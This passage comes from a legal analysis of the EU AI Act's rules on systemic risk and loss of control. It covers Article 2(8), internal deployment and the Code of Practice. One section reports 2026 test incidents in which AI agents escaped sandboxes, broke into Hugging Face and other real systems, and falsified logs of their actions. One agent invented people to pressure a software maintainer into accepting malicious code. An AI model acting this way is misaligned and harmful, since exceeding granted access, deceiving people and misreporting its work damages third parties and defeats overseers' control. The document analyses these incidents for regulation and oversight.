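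A duty to assess should therefore require less evidence than a ban, especially since in *Pfizer* the court treated the assessment as the way to find out whether a danger has scientific support. EU law on medicines and pesticides requires tests before there is any evidence of danger. A manufacturer has to test whether a new pesticide causes cancer even if nobody suspects that it does, and in *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019) the Court found no conflict between the precautionary principle and a law that leaves those tests to the applicant.

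There has to be some lower limit, though, or "reasonably" would mean nothing and a provider would have to investigate every scenario that anybody had ever imagined. The provider also has some good arguments against borrowing too much from these cases:

- The precautionary principle comes from the treaty's rules on the environment, and the courts extended it to health. No article of the AI Act names it. Its use for damage to computer systems, as in Case B, is much less settled than its use for food.
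- In *Pfizer*, the judges gave a public authority wide latitude on a complex scientific question. Under Article 55, the provider makes the assessment and may have to pay a fine if the Commission finds it inadequate, which is a reason for judges to be less deferential to the Commission.

Article 55 also requires mitigation, and the evidence needed to justify a measure should depend on how much it burdens the provider. Running a few hundred extra tests is a small burden. If the Commission wanted a provider to withdraw a model because of the risk of loss of control, that would be close to a ban, and *Pfizer* and *Monsanto* would apply almost directly.

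### A strong and a weak sense

Whether the evidence is good enough to call loss of control reasonably foreseeable depends on what the term means. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), many writers describe loss of control without explaining what control is or what people lose.

In its strong sense, loss of control is lasting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes a definition from this year's international report on AI safety, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly refers to systems that escape human control with no clear path to regaining it.

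In the weak sense of loss of control, an agent exceeds its authority for a time and the people responsible for it do not reliably direct or stop it, but they later regain control. The Code's definition is broad enough to include this, because it concerns the ability to "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model and does not require the loss to be permanent.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the strong sense for a good reason. It deals with emergency response, and its narrow definition reserves that response for catastrophic or existential dangers. It describes other scenarios as "concerning" but less urgent. But this definition is a poor guide to what a provider should test for, because testing is meant to prevent emergencies.

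### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) called it the first documented case of an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test and had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. They found ways to do both, then searched other firms' systems for help with the test. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

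Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 joined the attack. The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

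These figures are estimates. The researchers used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts, and they did not check OpenAI's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The order of events matters most for foreseeability. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

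Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that in six of them, about one in 23,500, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access.

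The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. They responded differently when the evidence suggested otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but found reasons to reject it. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

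The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the highest rate. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

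In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent deceiving a real person over a sustained period without being specifically told to.

There were warning signs before July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, said that experiments had found models that could tell tests from real use, and models that cheated on tests and learned to hide their plans to do so. The *Singapore Consensus* cites studies of models that copy themselves or resist being shut down, and suggests that evaluators track such abilities to make the assessment of loss of control more concrete. *Monsanto* refers to this kind of source, the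 most recent results of international research.

### Do tests count as evidence?

All of these incidents happened in tests, under unusual conditions.

| Incident | Safeguards missing | Other problems with the test | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer safeguards and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Some tasks may have had no solution | Limited private data taken | OpenAI began stopping the runs after an alert |
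| Anthropic | Usual filters and monitoring | Internet access was on by mistake, and the prompt stated that there was none | Credentials taken; access gained to a database with several hundred rows of data; malicious code ran on 15 systems | Anthropic found the runs later; one model had stopped by itself |
| AISI | Developers' cyber filters | Internet access was on deliberately, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no proper solution | No real-world harm found | AISI ended all runs within about an hour of the alert |

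A provider could argue that none of this would happen with a model on the market. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in its test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic states that its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were assessing their own products after the event, when they knew what to look for.

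Even if the findings are right, they don't make the danger hypothetical. The Commission does not accept that safeguards take a risk outside the definition of systemic risk. And a hundredfold reduction still leaves many failures in a widely used model. If agents exceeded their authority in one of every 100 risky tasks without safeguards and one of every 10,000 with them (invented figures), a million such tasks with safeguards would still produce 100 failures.

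The better objection is that in every incident somebody had told the agents to break into something. The customer in Case B probably wanted a long, routine piece of office work, and an agent attacking the wrong target during a hacking exercise is weak evidence that another agent would attack anything during office work. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

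However, the companies' explanations suggest a cause that also exists outside hacking tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. AISI also suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. An agent that cannot finish its work with the access it has may look for more access, even in ordinary work such as accounting. This is an inference, since no incident here tested it with ordinary work, but a reasonable provider would check it.

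Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But intent is irrelevant under Article 3(65), and the damage to the firms in Case B is the same whatever the agents intended.

A provider might also argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen these risks because even experts were surprised. AISI did not anticipate the extent and severity of what its agents did, and an investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they were surprised. This argument has some force for a model released before July 2026. But the experts were mainly surprised by how far the agents went, and a provider only has to foresee the kind of harm, not its details. Providers of later models can no longer claim surprise, and the same investigator called the attack "a major warning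 shot".

### Is a lasting loss of control still hypothetical?

The incidents are much weaker evidence for loss of control in the strong sense. OpenAI and AISI stopped runs while they were in progress, and neither reports that an agent resisted. Anthropic discovered its incidents only in a later review. The difficulty, above all at OpenAI, was noticing what the agents were doing, not regaining control of a computer from them. Anthropic also reports that its models neither copied themselves elsewhere nor deliberately tried to escape. A lasting loss of control would probably require a model to keep running on computers that its provider cannot reach, despite a determined effort to find it.

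The event closest to this is OpenAI's attempt to clean up its systems in early July, because the agents regained within days what they had lost. But the staff did not understand what the agents were doing, so it is hard to tell how the agents would have fared against people who did.

Experts' estimates of the likelihood of a lasting loss of control vary widely, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, by which they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero.

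This is close to what a provider would argue in court, but *Pfizer* answers it. Scientists in that case also did not know for certain whether resistance passed from farm animals to people in a way that would harm patients, so the true risk might have been zero. The judges accepted the ban because scientific evidence pointed towards a danger. A risk is hypothetical in the legal sense if only conjecture supports it, not merely because its size or even its existence is uncertain.

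The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports both sides. According to the report, current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, and there is too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to it. The report also describes growing experimental evidence of the relevant abilities and tells policymakers to prepare. The July incidents, which happened after it was written, do not settle the question, but they make its judgement that there is no immediate risk look less secure. OpenAI now writes that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", though it does not claim that these would be permanent.

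On this evidence, the Commission could reasonably ask a provider to assess the risk of a lasting loss of control. It would find it much harder to justify withdrawing a model on that ground alone, because the scientific support is thin and withdrawal would be drastic.

### Which sense does the definition need?

Article 3(65) requires harm to one of the five interests and a significant impact on the market. It does not require the harm, or the loss of control that causes it, to last. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage although companies eventually rebuilt their networks. An agent that disabled a region's hospitals for three days would harm public health and public security even if engineers then switched it off.

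The Commission can therefore rely on the weak sense if it can show a link to serious damage. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier took a similar approach in October 2026, when he told journalists that the Act applies to "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market", The New Indian Express reports. He added that the Act applies from the testing phase, which is a separate legal question.

Agents have already gone beyond their authority, sometimes without anyone noticing for days. No such episode has yet caused serious damage, but such damage is reasonably foreseeable. The agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters and one of OpenAI's own, with which they could have done far more than look for clues about a test. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This evidence is specific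 enough to meet the standard in *Monsanto*, where the Court did not require Italy to show that the maize had made anyone ill.

The July incidents are relevant to models that customers can run as agents with network access, like the one in Case B. They prove very little about a chatbot without tools.

The release date also matters. If the provider in Case B released its model early in 2025, it could argue with some plausibility that it had only laboratory experiments and a phrase in recital 110 to go on. It would probably still have had to assess the danger, but a court might excuse a superficial assessment. A provider that releases such a model now should at least find out how long an agent could exceed its authority before anyone noticed, and what damage it could do in that time.

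## Is a model that escapes control before its release covered?

In Case B, the agent got out of control while a customer was using a released model. Suppose instead that the provider has not released the model yet. While its staff are testing the agent, it begins to act against its instructions. They cannot reliably stop it, and it damages the computer systems of firms in several EU countries. The harm and the capabilities behind it are the same as in Case B. But Article 2(8) excludes pre-release testing from the Act, and in autumn 2026 four members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publicly disagreed with the Commission about how far that exclusion goes.

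### What Article 2(8) excludes

In the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(8) exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Under the definitions in the same copy, placing a model on the market, or releasing it, means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" applies only to AI systems and includes supplying a system for one's own use.

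The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) supports the same conclusion, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On the literal text, the model in the changed Case B is therefore not yet a general-purpose AI model. A company that has never released such a model is also not a provider on this reading, since releasing a model is part of what makes a company its provider.

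EU product law normally regulates products when they are sold. A carmaker may crash prototypes on its own track, because the safety rules apply to the cars it sells. This approach makes sense as long as a danger reaches the public through the sale, but an AI agent with network access can reach the public during testing.

Article 2(8) does, however, keep testing in real-world conditions within the Act. The Commission might argue that the test became real-world testing as soon as the agent reached real firms. This would be difficult to argue because Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Nobody was gathering data from the firms that the agent damaged. The argument would be stronger for a test in which the developer deliberately gave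 its agents internet access, as AISI did.

Even then, the exception only removes the exclusion. It does not make the model count as released or its developer count as a provider, so it does not by itself trigger Article 55. It matters mostly for high-risk systems, since the Act has detailed rules for testing them in the real world.

### The provisions that point the other way

The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their release and use. According to recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Recital 114 calls for evaluating a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and for taking appropriate measures throughout its lifecycle.

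In the Guidelines, the Commission says that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run in which a model learns from most of its data. This run can start many months before release. The duty to notify the Commission can arise even earlier, when a company plans its computing use.

A provider would reply that Article 2 limits the whole Act, so Article 55 cannot apply to anything Article 2 excludes, and that recitals cannot change this. The Commission would reply that courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly, and that the word "development" in Article 55 must have some effect.

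The two articles are compatible if a company's duties begin before it can infringe them. A manufacturer has to test a pressure cooker before selling it, but it breaks no product rule if it designs a dangerous cooker and scraps it. Similarly, a provider has to evaluate its model before release, and it infringes Article 55 if it releases the model without doing so. The Commission can then look back at how the provider dealt with risks during development. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, gave The New Indian Express much the same account, saying that a developer must have dealt with the model's safety risks by the date of release.

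Under this look-back reading, the provider in the changed Case B has not infringed Article 55 when the agent escapes. If it releases the model six months later, it must have dealt with the cause of the escape by then, and it could hardly claim that a repeat was unforeseeable. If it abandons the model, the Commission cannot fine it under Article 55, however much damage the agent did. The duty to report serious incidents is also in Article 55 and has the same limit, so the provider would not have to tell the AI Office about the escape under that article.

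Article 2(8) leaves other laws in force, but the criminal law on computer attacks generally requires intent, and nobody intended this attack.

### A provider that already has models on the market

The companies most likely to build such an agent already sell models in the EU. That makes a difference in two situations.

Article 2(8) excludes only activities before release from the Act, so it does not cover new tests of a model that is already on the market. For example, if Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.7 when it ran the tests in which the model reached real systems, the exclusion would not apply to those tests.

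The other is a new version of a released model. In the Guidelines, the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If a company releases a model in March, trains it further and tests the result in June, the model tested in June is already on the market, even if the company plans to sell the new version under another name. A model from a fresh pre-training run is a new model. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model came from a fresh run, so the Commission would have to ask.

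For a new model, the Commission could argue that the company is already a provider and that Article 55 refers to the development of models with systemic risk in general, so the company must manage the risks of everything it develops. This is a serious argument, and it fits the Act's purpose better than the alternative. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which applies model by model, and with Article 3(63), under which the new model does not yet count as a general-purpose AI model. It would also have the odd effect that, if two companies ran the same dangerous test, only the one already selling an older chatbot in Europe would have duties.

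The Commission can still get at the problem indirectly. An escape during a test is evidence about the company's monitoring and security, which often protect its released models as well. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for those, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents it needs to check compliance. It first used this power on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and monitoring once a model is available on the market. The Commission is also looking into the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations during tests, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

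### A model used only inside the company

A company can also finish testing a model and let its own staff use it without ever selling it. This practice is common. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and METR found in 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the most thorough legal analysis of the practice.

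Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but he argues that it often does. His more persuasive argument has four steps:

1. To be useful, a model needs tools and permissions, and a model combined with these is an AI system.
2. A company that lets its own staff use the system in the EU supplies it "for own use in the Union", which is putting it into service.
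3. Under recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service.
4. The duties for models, including Article 55, therefore apply.

The third step is the weakest because it depends on a recital. Article 3(11) mentions own use for systems, but Article 3(10), which governs the release of models, does not. A company could argue that the drafters left own use out of Article 3(10) on purpose. Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that using a model in the provider's own business counts as placing it on the market. He concedes that this would remove most of the difference between the two terms. In the Guidelines, the Commission lists internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, though it ties the example to the conditions in recital 97.

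Those conditions exempt a model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption is hard to apply. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini models. The company says AlphaEvolve has made data centres, chip design and the training of Gemini models more efficient. Customers benefit from these improvements, but Google could offer its services without them, so it is unclear whether the processes count as essential.

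The exemption probably doesn't apply to the most capable models. The next sentence of recital 97, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for harm. Since this directly follows the exemption, "always" most naturally means that these models don't benefit from it. The following sentence again excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. So an advanced model is probably covered when the company uses it internally, but not when it is only being tested.

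The line between testing and work is not sharp. Anthropic said it had deployed snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", so the model was in training and in use at the same time. The most sensible dividing line is the point at which staff begin to rely on the agent's output for their ordinary work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so that incident counts as testing.

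AI companies may also claim that they use their internal models for research. Article 2(6) exempts a model or system only if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody "specifically" developed it and put it into service. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He explains the difference by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, whereas product-oriented research can take place in full-scale production. On this reading, the exemption would not cover an agent that helps to train a company's next commercial model, but it would cover a "model organism", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.

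Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development. The words "specifically" and "sole" support his conclusion better, because a general-purpose model that also writes legal memos and marketing copy has not been developed for science alone. One uncomfortable result of his reading is that a model organism would remain exempt if it escaped, even though its makers had trained it to misbehave.

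This assumes that the company uses the system in the EU. If its American staff run the agent on American servers, nobody has put it into service in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems outside the EU whose output people use in the Union, and Pistillo gives the example of research results that a company sends to its European staff. But if an escaped agent attacked a European firm, the firm wouldn't be using the agent's output in any ordinary sense. Recital 22 also refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, and the company would not have intended the escape.

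### A developer with no product in the EU

The Act does not cover a developer that has never offered a model or system in the EU and does not use one there, even if its agent shuts down hospitals in three member states. The harm would have a significant impact on the Union market, but that is a condition for calling a risk systemic and doesn't determine whom the Act binds.

The same is true if the model copies itself to computers in the EU, or if thieves take it there. In neither case does a business supply the model in the course of a commercial activity.

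### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, four MEPs called for a new AI liability law, after the Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal in 2025. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* names them as Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. In calling for the law, they warned of "legislative gaps" and argued that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", The New Indian Express reports.

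The Commission rejected this. Its spokesman, Regnier, replied that once a loss of control affects the internal market, the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase". He also included cyber-attacks and biological or chemical misuse. The Commission does not appear to have published legal reasoning for this. On its own website, it takes a position closer to the MEPs', stating that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

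Taken literally, both claims are too broad.

| The agent escapes during ... | The MEPs' claim | Regnier's claim | Better reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a test of a released model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| a test of a new model that the provider later releases | Not covered | Covered | Covered from release, looking back |
| a test of a new model that the provider abandons | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
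| the company's ordinary work in the EU | Not addressed | Covered | Probably covered |
| a test by a developer with nothing in the EU | Not covered | Not covered, as it is not a provider | Not covered |

Regnier's answer also implies that the Act applies only once a loss of control has happened, but Article 55 requires providers to look for the danger in advance. If the Act did not apply to a test before the agent escaped, the damage afterwards could not make it apply. His answer is defensible if he meant that providers must manage the risks of testing for the models they release. The MEPs are right about the third row of the table.

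The MEPs' wider complaint does not depend on Article 2(8), because the Act gives victims no right to compensation whether or not the model has been released. New EU rules on product liability take effect on 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so the firms in Case B could not. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that in October the Commission defended its withdrawal of the earlier proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported later that month that Parliament was split over reviving it.

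The July 2026 amendments seem to have left the exclusion unchanged. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as mainly postponing the deadlines for high-risk systems and simplifying procedures, with the core requirements unchanged. The MEPs' complaint in September supports this, because McNamara had steered the amending law through Parliament as its rapporteur and would hardly have complained about an exclusion that it had removed.

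Closing the gap would probably take another amendment, because the Commission cannot override Article 2(8) with guidelines. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers are already calling for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe. The drafting would not be difficult, since California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo contrasts with the AI Act, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models.

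## Did the Code of Practice go beyond what the legislators wrote?

Most of the companies that build the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to test for weapons risks and loss of control even though the meaning of Article 3(65) is unsettled. Both dangers are on the Code's compulsory list, but Article 3(65) names neither, so a provider could argue that the experts behind the Code invented duties the legislators never voted for. Several of those legislators made the opposite complaint in March 2025, protesting that the experts were narrowing the Act by making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary.

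A code can go beyond the Act by listing a danger that the Act does not treat as a systemic risk, or by requiring more work on a systemic risk than Article 55 does. Companies that accuse the Code of overreach are often objecting to the amount of work, which does not affect whether loss of control or weapons belong on the list.

### What Article 56 asks a code to do

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act "relatively vague" on this point. Codes of practice are supposed to supply the detail. Under Article 56(2), they should, among other things, identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks in the EU and their sources, and set out proportionate measures and procedures for assessing and managing those risks.

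Identifying types of systemic risk involves naming specific dangers, and under recital 116 the Code should help establish a "risk taxonomy". But the mandate covers only systemic risks as Article 3(65) defines them. The drafters could decide which dangers fit that definition, though they had no power to add one that doesn't.

In a box in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. It suggested that the list of risks might be better placed in its own guidelines. But the list stayed in the Code, so it commits only the companies that sign.

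The Commission appointed independent experts, not officials or legislators, to lead the drafting of the Code, according to the experts' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups commented. The experts received 354 submissions on their first draft and 336 on their second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

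### From six compulsory risks to four

The Code's first draft, dated 14 November 2024, committed signatories to treating six dangers as systemic risks. It described loss of control in a single line, as issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous models. The experts had not yet settled on a test for whether a risk is systemic, and in the same draft they asked readers which criteria to use.

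The second draft, a month later, had five risks and a set of criteria. Some came from Article 3(65), but the experts left out two parts of the definition: their version required a "significant impact" without mentioning the Union market, and it omitted the value chain. Other criteria concerned the nature of the danger, such as how fast the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. The rest were practical:

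- Major international documents recognise the risk.
- Providers of models can assess it.
- Somebody has already shown how to assess at least part of it.

These practical criteria are sensible for choosing what to ask of every signatory, but they are not part of the definition of systemic risk, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for can still qualify.

The second draft renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and tied it to harm. The renamed category covered the inability to control powerful autonomous models that may "as a result pose threats to public safety" or bring about other systemic risks. This is close to the better reading of Article 3(65), under which loss of control is a source of harm rather than a harm in itself.

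By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list was down to four risks. A sample framework that METR based mainly on this draft covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination had moved to an appendix of risks that providers could choose to consider.

| Danger | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
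|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, with disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary | Signatories must consider it but need not find it systemic |
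| AI models that do AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | A possible source of loss of control |

Weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control were on the list from the first draft to the last. All the movement concerned the other entries.

### What the final Appendix 1 contains

Appendix 1 of the final Code published by the European Commission has four parts. The first three follow almost exactly the wording of Article 56(2) on the type, nature and sources of systemic risks.

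The five types of risk are risks to the interests listed in Article 3(65). The appendix gives examples that signatories must draw on when they look for risks. These include major accidents, the concentration of power, non-consensual sexual images, and risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes.

The part on the nature of systemic risks has three essential characteristics, all from Article 3(65):

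1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
3. "Said impact" can spread at scale across the value chain.

This restored the references to the market and the value chain, which the experts had left out in December. The Code also lists six contributing characteristics, including speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate damage. The contributing characteristics fit a biological weapon better than the essential ones do.

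The third essential characteristic matches the German version of the Act, in which the impact must be able to spread, rather than the French version, in which the risk itself must be able to spread. Biological weapons fit the German version badly, but the experts listed them anyway. The Code doesn't apply the three characteristics to the listed risks, so outsiders can't tell how the experts dealt with the poor fit, or whether they noticed it.

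The last part lists the four specified systemic risks, which are "treated as" systemic when a signatory identifies its risks. This part has no direct counterpart in Article 56(2).

### What follows from "treated as"

For most risks, the Code has signatories compile a list based on the five types, analyse each risk's characteristics and sources, and decide which ones are systemic. Signatories skip this analysis for the four specified risks, because they must treat those as systemic for every covered model.

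Suppose a signatory is about to release an advanced chatbot that cannot use tools. It considers discrimination, finds that older models discriminate just as much, and concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It can stop there, as long as it describes the process in its report to the AI Office. It can't dismiss loss of control this way, even if it has good reasons to think that a chatbot without tools could never have a significant impact on the Union market. It has to write scenarios in which humans lose control of the model, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

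Similarly, if the provider in Case A supplied its model only to a few vetted customers, it might argue under the Act that the danger of a biological weapon could not spread along the value chain. Under the Code, that argument would be irrelevant at the identification stage.

The rules for specified risks are also stricter later on. For each one, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. Capability tiers are an awkward fit for loss of control, which depends partly on what a model tends to do. Signatories may add tendencies to their tiers, but must still include capabilities.

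Signatories must treat loss of control as a systemic risk, but doing so does not mean admitting that a model is dangerous. A signatory may still estimate the risk as very low and release the model. If the model poses no new risk scenarios and performs no better on relevant benchmarks than one that has already passed an assessment, it may also count as "similarly safe or safer", in which case the signatory need not hire outside evaluators for that risk.

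The Act supports this approach for assessment, because Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks. A provider that decided beforehand that a danger lacked one of the three characteristics would often be guessing what the assessment would have found. The experts were entitled to rule out such guesses for four dangers that there is good reason to consider systemic in the most capable models.

The Code's phrase "treated as" does not show that a particular model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission cannot use it against a company that never signed the Code.

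### Complaints that the Code adds too much

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents would break into in July 2026, made the most direct attack on the list itself. In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), the company called loss of control a "speculative notion" that still lacked a clear definition and a threat model (an account of how the harm could come about). It considered CBRN a remote concern and thought the experts had borrowed their categories from the safety policies of a few large developers. It feared that small developers would have to spend money on unlikely dangers while more probable ones went unattended. Its own examples of systemic risk included a global computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

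Part of this criticism was fair. The first draft's one-line description of loss of control was hardly a definition. Hugging Face also objected that AI research by AI models is not a risk in itself, and the experts removed it from the list in the next draft. The final Code defines loss of control clearly enough to test against.

The rest of Hugging Face's objection now looks weaker. A danger can be foreseeable even if scientists have neglected it, and the incidents of 2026 supplied the threat model that Hugging Face had found lacking. It may be right to suspect that developers influenced the categories, since "established practice" was one of the experts' criteria, but a category's origin does not determine whether it meets Article 3(65). The large developers' policies could overlap with the recital because both reflect the same worries.

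MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* instead criticised the list as vague, arguing that entries such as large-scale manipulation left providers a wide margin for subjective judgement. This is a criticism of the drafting and does not imply that those entries fall outside the Act.

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, made a broader case against the third draft in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He argued that a code may clarify the Act's obligations but not create new ones, and that the Commission could not lawfully approve one that did. His main example was a commitment to have outside evaluators assess a model before its release. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do either. He also objected to several copyright measures and to the drafting procedure, in which nearly 1,000 participants worked to a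 short deadline without formal rules.

None of his examples concerns the choice of risks, so a lawyer could accept everything he wrote about evaluators and still think loss of control is a systemic risk.

He had a good point about evaluators. The final Code keeps outside evaluation as the normal rule, though a signatory may go without it if a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. Recital 114 mentions external testing only as one option. But under Article 56(2), codes are meant to set out measures and procedures, which gives the drafters some freedom to choose methods, and a company that dislikes the method can decline to sign and show compliance in another way. The Code goes beyond the minimum in Article 55 here, but that alone does not put it outside Article 56.

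The Code's commitment on model development is a stronger example of a duty that exceeds the Act. Signatories promise to continue developing a model or release it only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Article 55 probably does not cover a model that a company tests and then abandons, because Article 2(8) excludes activity before release. A signatory that loses control of such a model may therefore have broken its commitments under the Code without infringing the Act.

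Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act's scope. Since he did not name the measures, and the Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, his statement gives no reason to think that Meta objected to the four risks in particular. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, objected the same month to the work involved, saying that the Code placed a disproportionate burden on providers.

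### Complaints that it leaves too much out

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who led them for the Council, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They protested that the Code's third draft had "suddenly" made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this was never the intention of the final negotiations, and that a code must not reinterpret and narrow a text that the legislators had agreed on.

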